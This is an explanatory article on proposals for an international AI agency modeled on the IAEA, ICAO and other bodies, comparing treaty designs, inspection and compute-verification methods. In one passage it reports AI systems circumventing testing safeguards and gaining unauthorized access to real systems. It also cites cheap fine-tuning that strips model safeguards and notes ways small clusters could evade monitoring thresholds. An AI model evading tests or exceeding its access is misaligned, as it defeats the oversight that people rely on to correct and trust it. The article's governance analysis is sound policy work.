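# Proposals for an International AI Agency Modeled on the IAEA, ICAO and Other Bodies

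## What an international AI agency would be

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental organization that would oversee the most capable AI systems. Depending on the proposal, it would write safety rules for these systems, inspect the companies that build them, or decide whether a company may build or release one. Researchers have published designs since 2018, and company heads, governments and UN officials later took up the idea. They often call it "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Other designs are modeled on the bodies that deal with civil aviation, chemical weapons, money laundering or climate science.

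As of December 2026, no international body can license or inspect frontier AI worldwide. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland in September, the leaders of some twenty countries asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The European Commission is the closest to an international inspector. Since 2 August 2026, it can request access to a model for evaluation and have it withdrawn from sale, but only in the EU market.

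### The technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the few developers able to train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An agency with authority over frontier AI would therefore have to keep revising which models it covers.

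A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The developer starts with a very large set of numbers, feeds the system text, code and images, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Runs of that size need large data centers and a lot of electricity. Ho and colleagues think these requirements may make big AI projects easier to track, which is why many designs have the agency monitor training in particular.

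Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the compute of a training run at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights (explained below) that the model uses at each step and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. A trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments give 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it before the run begins. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Compute is only a proxy for danger, since better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations.

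Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up a model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. Published weights can't be recalled, and users can alter them, for example to remove safeguards. An agency that learns of a dangerous model only after its weights have spread can do very little about it.

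### Why some people want oversight above the national level

People in almost any country can use a model over the internet, so a country with strict rules remains exposed to models that other countries regulate loosely. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, conclude that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside the country that adopts it. They point to models that can help reinvent dangerous chemicals or search software for flaws that threaten critical infrastructure. A criminal could use a model trained on one continent to cause harm on another. AI systems could also cause harm by accident. The signatories of the September call wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

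Competition between states is another reason. If a government makes its developers wait for safety tests, its country alone loses sales and perhaps military advantage, while every country benefits from avoiding an accident. Each government may therefore want all of them to regulate but be unwilling to go first. Ho and colleagues found opponents of AI regulation citing national competitiveness in 2023 and thought this pressure might grow. An agreement eases the problem only if each party can check that the others are keeping it, which is the main argument for international inspectors.

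Countries without frontier developers also want access. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley told a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a framework with independent oversight within a year.

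In June 2026, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Aerdts (2026), a state secretary in the Dutch government, confirmed in answer to written questions that European users had lost access through a domestic American decision in which Europe had no say and no appeal. This gives other governments a reason to want a vote in an international agency. Yet the US government needed no treaty to take frontier models offline everywhere, and since few countries host frontier developers, a handful of national regulators could arguably do much of what an agency would do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lean toward this national approach. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three want the United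 States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

Not everyone who accepts the cross-border argument concludes that there should be an agency. The nine governments that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, agreed that frontier models "transcend national borders" but left safety standards to national authorities. The argument is a good case for coordination, but whether coordination requires an organization with its own staff and powers depends mostly on how far states trust one another to regulate without being monitored.

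### The parts of an intergovernmental organization

States create an intergovernmental organization by agreement, usually a treaty, and it has its own organs, staff and budget. The agreement sets out the organization's mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. A state that signs is normally bound only once it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty takes effect when enough states have ratified. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026, requires three ratifications (Magliveras 2026). The treaty that bans nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and for that reason has never taken effect. A mandate can also grow later. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened its role, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts.

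All members meet in an assembly, normally with one vote per state. The IAEA's assembly, the General Conference, meets only once a year, so a smaller council of elected or designated states makes decisions between meetings. This council, the Board of Governors, has 35 seats, some of which go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology without needing the wider membership's approval. In an organization that carries out inspections, a council seat is especially valuable because the council receives the findings and decides how to respond.

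A director general leads the secretariat, which is made up of the permanent staff, including any inspectors. They work for the organization and must not take instructions from their home governments. Member states pay for the regular work through assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set by a formula based largely on the size of each state's economy. Many organizations also accept voluntary contributions, usually for particular projects.

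Companies are not members of such an organization. Its rules bind states, which then pass laws that bind companies. This extra step matters for AI because, as Magliveras notes, private companies do most of the development. An agency could regulate a developer only through the government of the country where the developer works, unless the agency's founding agreement gave it direct authority over companies.

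### Setting standards, inspecting and licensing

An international AI agency could set standards, inspect data centers, or license training runs. Public debate conflates these powers, but they require very different things of states. Suppose a company plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An agency that sets standards would publish in advance the tests that such a model should pass and the security that should protect its weights, and leave the company or its government to apply them. An agency that inspects would use inspectors or instruments to find out whether the data center ran the computation that the company declared and whether the tests took place. An agency that licenses would have to approve the run before it could begin.

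Delay affects standard-setting, inspection and licensing differently. If a new standard is late, the old one stays in force. If an inspection is late, inspectors find any violation after it has happened. If a licence is late, the company's work stops. A licensing agency therefore needs deadlines, an appeals process and enough experts to read every application. It will also share the blame for whatever it approves.

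Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring methods, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to reviews of a country's regulation, to the detection and inspection of large data centers. They expect agreement to get harder as the monitoring gets more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that international proposals depend on tools, such as metering built into chips, that were not yet good enough for governance. Proposals also sometimes combine inspection with licensing. Ho and colleagues, for example, list audits and the issuing of licences under one function, "monitor compliance".

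The comparison with the IAEA adds to the confusion, because the IAEA inspects reactors but national governments license them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes international authority as covering verification and reporting, with the consent of states, while national authorities regulate their own nuclear industries. The "IAEA for AI" that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2026 differs from this model. Axios describes it as a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closer to the IAEA. National rules could require approval before training and a further check before release, and an international agency would harmonize and monitor the national regimes. *International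 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further, proposing a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold and could pause development. This comes close to licensing, although a training run could still proceed until the network intervened.

The EU's new powers amount to inspection backed by strong penalties rather than licensing, because a company may release its model without waiting for approval. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission can ask for information and access, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also have a model recalled.

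### The precedents

Eight bodies serve as models in the rest of the discussion.

| Body | What it oversees | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States' pledges not to divert nuclear material to weapons | Inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The ban on chemical weapons | Can inspect any site in a member state at short notice if another member asks |
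| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) | The ban on nuclear test explosions, not yet in force | Runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects explosions |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Safety and security of international civil aviation | Audits each state's oversight of its airlines and publishes results |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | National controls on money laundering and terrorist financing | Publicly lists countries with weak controls and can call for countermeasures |
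| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Nothing; it assesses climate science | Issues reports whose summaries governments approve line by line |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exports of nuclear material, equipment and technology | Agrees export rules that members apply through their own permits |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Safety at its members' nuclear power plants | Sends teams from other operators to review a plant |

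Of the models discussed here, only the IAEA, the OPCW and ICAO are full intergovernmental organizations under a treaty in force. The CTBTO is still a preparatory commission. Governments run the FATF and the Nuclear Suppliers Group without a founding treaty, two UN bodies set up the IPCC, and WANO's members are power plant operators. An "agency" can therefore be much less formal than the word suggests. For AI, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already has a role similar to the IPCC's. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres described the panel as giving all countries the same evidence to work from.

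None of the eight licenses private companies. National governments issue any permits the law requires, such as those for reactors, pilots and exporters of centrifuge parts. An international agency that licensed training runs would therefore have a power that none of these bodies has. The IAEA, which most people consider the most powerful of the eight, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University. The center's researchers compared inspection regimes using a database covering 33 arms-control treaties, and they expect an AI treaty to need its own model, probably a hybrid.

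### The order of decisions

Anyone designing an agency, or judging a design for one, can take the decisions in the following order. Each answer narrows the later choices.

1. What should the agency do? Writing standards takes a modest staff and little intrusion. Inspection takes rights of entry, and licensing takes a legal ban for the licence to lift.
2. Which precedent fits that task, given that anyone with the files can copy a model's weights and nobody can copy a ton of uranium?
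3. How far does its authority reach? It may deal only with governments or also with companies, and the founders have to decide whether armed forces fall under it.
4. Who joins, and who votes? A few states that host frontier developers could decide quickly, while a body open to all has a better claim to speak for everyone exposed to the risk. The United States and China were both missing from the September call when it came out, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported.
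5. Who pays, and who works there? Inspectors of AI need skills for which the inspected companies pay very well, and slow rulemaking could leave the agency with rules for last year's models.
6. Should one body do everything, or should several divide the work?
7. How do its founders begin: with a new treaty, with a new task for an existing organization, or with an informal group of states that acquires a treaty later, if at all?

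## What published designs ask an agency to do

Published designs differ widely on what an agency should do. Some authors want a forum where governments can agree on principles. Others want inspectors in data centers, and a few want one international laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced models. Two papers from 2023 offer a convenient way to sort these ideas.

### Four institutions

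Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body could perform. Four concern technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. They divide these functions among four institutions.

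A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for governments, as the IPCC does for climate, but it would have much less science to assess. Ho and colleagues cite an IPCC assessment by 234 scientists from 66 countries that drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce when Ho and colleagues wrote. Governments might also press the commission for conclusions that suit them.

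An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. This is closest to what most people mean by an AI agency. Persuading states to join would be difficult, so Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI models or computing power.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop models for countries that companies serve poorly, much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in low-income countries. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help places without the infrastructure and training to use it. They also worry that spreading general-purpose models would spread dangerous capabilities.

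An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France. The project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and the companies may refuse to share models that outsiders could copy.

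Ho and colleagues also matched the functions to aims. They see no need to monitor compliance or control inputs when the aim is to spread useful technology or harmonize regulation. They answer "maybe" for making development safe, and "yes" to both only for managing rivalry between states. The case for strong powers therefore depends mostly on rivalry. A good standard may be enough if developers are careless because nobody has worked out what careful practice is, but probably not if they are careless because a competitor is close behind.

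### Seven models, and which of them need coercion

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The table matches these models to the four institutions and lists the power each would need over states or companies that don't want to cooperate.

| Model | Closest of the four institutions | Usual precedent | Power over the unwilling |
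|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | None |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Governance Organization, in part | OECD, G7, G20 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Governance Organization | ICAO, FATF | Some, if members restrict trade with countries that fall short |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance or controls inputs | IAEA | Rights of entry and a way to stop violations |
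| Stabilization and emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board | A duty to report incidents |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project, or the Collaborative if it builds models | CERN, ITER | None, unless the laboratory has a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | None, though it can refuse access |

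An agency needs coercive power for any function that a single important refusal would defeat. A scientific commission can still publish when a company withholds data, although its report will have gaps. Inspection is more vulnerable to refusal, because the data center that inspectors can't enter may be the one that matters. International agencies have no police, so their member states must apply any coercion through national laws, export controls and sanctions.

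None of the four institutions handles emergency response, but Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists it as one of seven building blocks. One proposal in the review, by Gutierrez, borrows the "red notice" from Interpol, the police organization. A secretariat could send all members a notice about a dangerous system, and the developer could contest it before an arbitration board. Issuing a notice requires far less power than imposing a ban, but it happens after someone has built the system.

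### Designs from 2018 to 2023

Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation in 2018. According to Maas and Villalobos, it would host discussions and write nonbinding standards for national policymakers, and would preferably be based in a neutral country. It could start informally and gain a firmer legal basis later, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did when it grew into the World Trade Organization. Many later authors also propose convening governments first and adding powers afterward, though nothing obliges the governments to take the second step.

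Also in 2018, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a stricter design, a global watchdog with legal authority to halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive work. The agency Chesterman proposed in 2021 has a narrower purpose: it would write safety standards, trace "rogue" AI to those responsible and warn of emergencies. Its main red line would cover lethal weapons without meaningful human control and systems that nobody can control or contain.

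Marcus and Reuel brought the idea to general readers in *The Economist* in April 2023. Their International Agency for AI would convene experts and develop technical tools and policy, but it would have no power over anyone. Weeks later, OpenAI's cofounders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that Guterres supported the idea. Other proposals followed.

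Other authors in 2023 asked for much more than Marcus and Reuel. Chowdhury wanted a company-funded body that could order companies to change a generative model or stop its use. PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted an agency to approve deployments and large training runs. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked governments to have the UN's International Law Commission draft a treaty for an agency modeled on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues preferred an agency that would certify countries.

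### MAGIC: one developer for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a body that would build AI itself. MAGIC would be the only institution permitted to train models above a compute threshold, for which they suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would forbid everyone else from exceeding it and would require cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, to block any above the threshold. To make the ban last, member states would also restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal.

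The case for a monopoly starts with the concern that auditing a finished model may come too late, since dangerous capabilities can appear during training. MAGIC would therefore begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to rebuild them in a form that researchers can understand and prove safe. It would move on to more capable models only after doing so. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, but few would have access to the most advanced research.

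Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Many laboratories would probably make faster progress on safety than one. If MAGIC found a way to get the same capability from a smaller opaque model and the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them far stronger. The threshold would also have to fall as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the proposal appeared would take 10²⁴ three years later.

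They do not address how states would agree to the ban or write it into law. This is a large gap because the ban has to hold for years before the laboratory has much to offer in return. The proposal was still influential. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, cites it as a promising model.

### Bargains between rivals

Later authors paid more attention to what would make powerful states join. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make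 about the nuclear order.

Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at Oxford who had worked on ITER and at the European Southern Observatory, argued for a UN-backed agency in 2025. "Necessity, not goodwill, drives collaboration," he said (EIN Presswire, 2025). ITER offers its members a share in a machine that would be very expensive to build alone. The United States and China can each develop frontier AI without the other, so the comparison with ITER works only if they come to fear the technology more than falling behind.

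At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie urges Washington to reject any trade of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Supporters of an agency that depends on such a trade would have to overcome this objection in Washington before talks on its statute began.

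### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a treaty text with definitions and numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, want to stop everyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

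The agreement would set up an Executive Council with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the director general and approve challenge inspections (inspections of a site that a member suspects). All its proactive decisions would require consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep a list of permitted training methods, among other tasks, and either council member could veto its decisions. The council could invite other states to join its debates and could admit new members later.

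Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that fewer governments have to agree on changes. When China and the United States disagree, the existing limits stay in place, which suits a treaty meant to stop something. The same rule looks worse for inspections because, read literally, it would let either country block a challenge inspection of its own data centers. The draft partly compensates by protecting each country's right to gather intelligence on the other.

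The main limits are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate they need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²². The owner of a small unmonitored cluster would therefore struggle to break the outright ban but could easily evade the approval requirement.

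The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues argue that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, ordinary computers will eventually be enough to reach it, and no government could or should monitor them all. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

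They admit that governments could abuse such powers and that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies the agreement. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a few years of caution would be enough, has little reason to accept a halt of this length. Someone who doesn't share their forecast could more easily support the staged version in their appendix, which begins with transparency and confidence-building.

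### Designs of 2026 and what has changed

Two designs from 2026 would have the agency do less. Karanasios, a professor at the University of Queensland, wants a body modeled on ICAO and the IAEA, with mandatory third-party audits of AI models. He concedes it would have flaws but prefers it to relying on the companies' good intentions, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026).

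*The Open-Weight Paradox* outlines an IAEA-like system for a world in which people can download powerful models. The system would rely on attestation, in which a chip produces a verifiable record of what it has run, rather than on restricting the models. The proposal responds to a weakness in compute thresholds, which catch only large training runs. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on as few as ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safeguards. But attestation would not cover the many older chips that lack the necessary features.

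The table compares fifteen designs. Where an author names no precedent, it gives the nearest type of body.

| Year | Authors | Precedent | Main power | Who is regulated | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Erdélyi and Goldsmith | GATT | Writes nonbinding standards | Nobody directly | States |
| 2018 | Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy | IAEA | Halts unlawful AGI projects | AGI developers | States, through the UN |
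| 2021 | Chesterman | IAEA | Sets standards, traces rogue AI | States and developers | States, with a standing board |
| 2023 | Marcus and Reuel | Expert forum | Convenes experts, develops tools | Nobody | Governments, companies and nonprofits |
| 2023 | Chowdhury | National regulator | Orders changes or a halt | Companies | Independent body with company funding |
| 2023 | PauseAI | IAEA | Approves large runs and deployments | Developers | States |
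| 2023 | The Elders | IAEA | Applies safety rules under a treaty | States and developers | UN members |
| 2023 | Ho and colleagues (Governance Organization) | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Sets standards, may monitor | Mainly states | All states, or frontier states first |
| 2023 | Trager and colleagues | ICAO | Certifies countries | States | States |
| 2023 | Hausenloy and colleagues | CERN, ITER | Holds a monopoly above 10²⁴ FLOP | All other developers | Open to all states |
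| 2024 | O'Keefe | Atoms for Peace | Withholds inputs from outsiders | Developers and nonmembers | Technologically advanced states |
| 2025 | Belfield | IAEA | Monitors national regulation | States | States |
| 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Nuclear arms control | Bans large runs, restricts research | Developers, researchers, chip owners | US and China decide, others join |
| 2026 | Karanasios | ICAO, IAEA | Requires third-party audits | Developers | States |
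| 2026 | *The Open-Weight Paradox* | IAEA | Verifies what chips run | Users of AI chips | States |

The strict designs have become more precise, which is a bigger change than any overall increase in strictness. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy already wanted to halt projects in 2018, and Karanasios asks for much less eight years later. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague in 2023, but two years later a government could work out from the MIRI draft which clusters its inspectors would have to find. The target of regulation has also moved from AI policy in general to training runs, and then to chips, research and the modification of finished models.

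Authors also disagree more openly about membership. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with co-leads from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, puts the UN at the center. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors a joint AGI project among several countries, which it says would probably be more feasible than a UN project but less legitimate and less likely to include China. These disagreements are partly about function, because a body that shares secrets has to exclude some countries that a body representing the world would have to try to include.

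### How to choose a function

A designer can work backward from a particular harm:

1. Name the harm and describe how it would happen.
2. Find the function that would prevent or reduce it.
3. Ask for the least power with which that function would work.
4. Check whether the agency's other functions would get in the way.

A thief who breaks into a developer's servers or bribes an employee can copy a model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies. An agency's useful function is therefore to prevent theft, by setting a common security standard and helping developers apply it. The agency could also run a warning system to tell other developers how the thief got in.

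Someone has to check that companies follow the standard, but it doesn't have to be international inspectors. National regulators could examine the companies while the agency reviews the regulators, or outside evaluators could examine them. More than 100 experts have signed an open letter asking frontier developers to give independent evaluators the same access as senior employees, according to *Human Resources Director*. For this harm, though, each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak. Security auditors should see the access logs and staff procedures but don't need to handle the weights.

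Distributing models to member countries would conflict with this work because it creates more copies to steal. The agency could offer remote use instead or leave distribution to another body. A harder problem is that some of the most capable thieves are likely to be the intelligence services of the agency's own members. A security standard makes theft harder for them, but a council that includes their governments is unlikely to punish them.

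An agency would need more power to deal with a race to automate AI research. Suppose two countries use AI to design better AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Scher and colleagues think this could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. If one country stops to run tests, its rival gains a lead that grows with each round. A published standard would not remove that disadvantage, so the two countries need monitoring that shows each whether the other has slowed down.

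If governments want only a warning, developers could report how much of their research AI performs and how much compute it uses, and inspectors could check the reports against activity in the data centers. Stopping the race would require a limit and a way to enforce it. A limit on training alone would miss much of the activity, because AI research is done by running models that are already trained, and the methods they discover reduce the compute that the next model needs. Scher and colleagues wanted their agreement in place before such systems existed, because controls on running models are more invasive than controls on training them. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so an agency founded now would have to monitor both the training and the running of models.

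An agency could start with very few members. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Other states would have to join or face restrictions within that time.

Adding joint safety research to the agency's work could make the race worse. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If the agency also trained frontier models, it would compete with the developers it inspects, unless it had a monopoly like MAGIC's. Its inspectors would in any case see research plans that rival developers would want. Because of these risks, the founders should probably start with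 a body that monitors and does no frontier research of its own.

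## How AI differs from nuclear material, chemicals and aircraft

An IAEA inspector at a fuel factory can weigh the uranium and compare the result with the factory's records. A shortfall matters because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb takes. Anyone using a precedent to design an AI agency should ask which features of the regulated thing made the methods work, and whether AI has those features or a usable substitute. If it has neither, another method may still work, and the difference counts against having an agency only if no method would.

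Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject IAEA inspections as a model for AI, although they call them extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

The designer of an AI agency also has to specify which nuclear precedent they mean. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) observe that people writing about AI often switch freely between two kinds of verification. IAEA safeguards check whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the AI equivalent would monitor how a country's data centers use their chips. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's weapons or tests, sometimes with on-site inspectors and sometimes only with remote sensors. For AI, that would mean two governments agreeing on a limit and on how each proves it is complying.

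### Something to weigh

Safeguards inspectors measure nuclear material in "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which a country could make one bomb. PRCP (2024), a research center in Prague, gives them as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235. Afina and Lewis add that these materials have such distinctive signatures that routine inspections can find tiny traces and expose secret work. They argue that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is software. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy likewise calls verification of a comprehensive ban "practically impossible", citing secrecy, the number of users and the speed at which the technology spreads.

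Training an AI model is much easier to see than the finished model. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He assumed that developers would keep scaling up, and he accepts that better algorithms would weaken his case. But even much smaller runs need conspicuous buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, and that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use. That result came from cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Power use alone also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

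AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler method. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of computing jobs. To find hidden projects, auditors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares.

Such access would reveal more than violations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave opportunities for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal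 AI companies' secrets easily, so inspectors would change little. That argument might persuade a government that has given up on protecting those secrets, but it is less likely to persuade a company that has just spent billions on a better training method.

### Scarce inputs

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up.

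Belfield answers that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain currently have only one to three. Critics mostly question how long this concentration will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that compute meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely. Chipmaking may be less concentrated by then.

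Withholding chips works only while they are scarce, but an agency could count them even if they were plentiful, as long as most came from a few factories and ended up in large clusters. Founders could therefore offer access to chips to attract early members, but should not make it the permanent basis of the agency. The chemical weapons and civil aviation regimes never depended on scarcity, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses and ICAO's members do not ration aircraft.

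### Copying

An AI model can be copied, while a country that wants a second reactor has to build it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop an AI model from spreading after an open release. The closest parallel among the precedents is probably the recipe for a nerve agent, which is also easy to copy, though using it requires ingredients and a laboratory. Running a model from its weights requires chips, but far fewer than training it did.

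This objection has no good reply. Once a model has spread, an agency can only address how people use it. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements about behavior, like the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how close warships came to each other but did not limit the ships themselves. That agreement also required advance notice of dangerous maneuvers, and they propose a similar requirement for large training runs.

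### Civilian use, private owners and speed

Nuclear power plants can run without bomb-grade uranium, which helps inspectors distinguish civilian from military activity. Klyman and Piliero find no such distinction in AI, where a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Chemicals are a closer comparison. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was used as a weapon in the First World War, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Inspectors can't determine a model's purpose from its weights, but an agency could require the same precautions for every model with a given capability, much as aviation rules require a sound airframe whether a plane carries passengers or cargo.

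A related objection, from the 2025 AI Frontiers essay, is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a treaty has no single step to prevent. This is a strong argument against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the gradual rise may help an agency that only monitors. Daley thinks rivals could agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the lead would be decisive, the country in front has little reason to accept monitoring.

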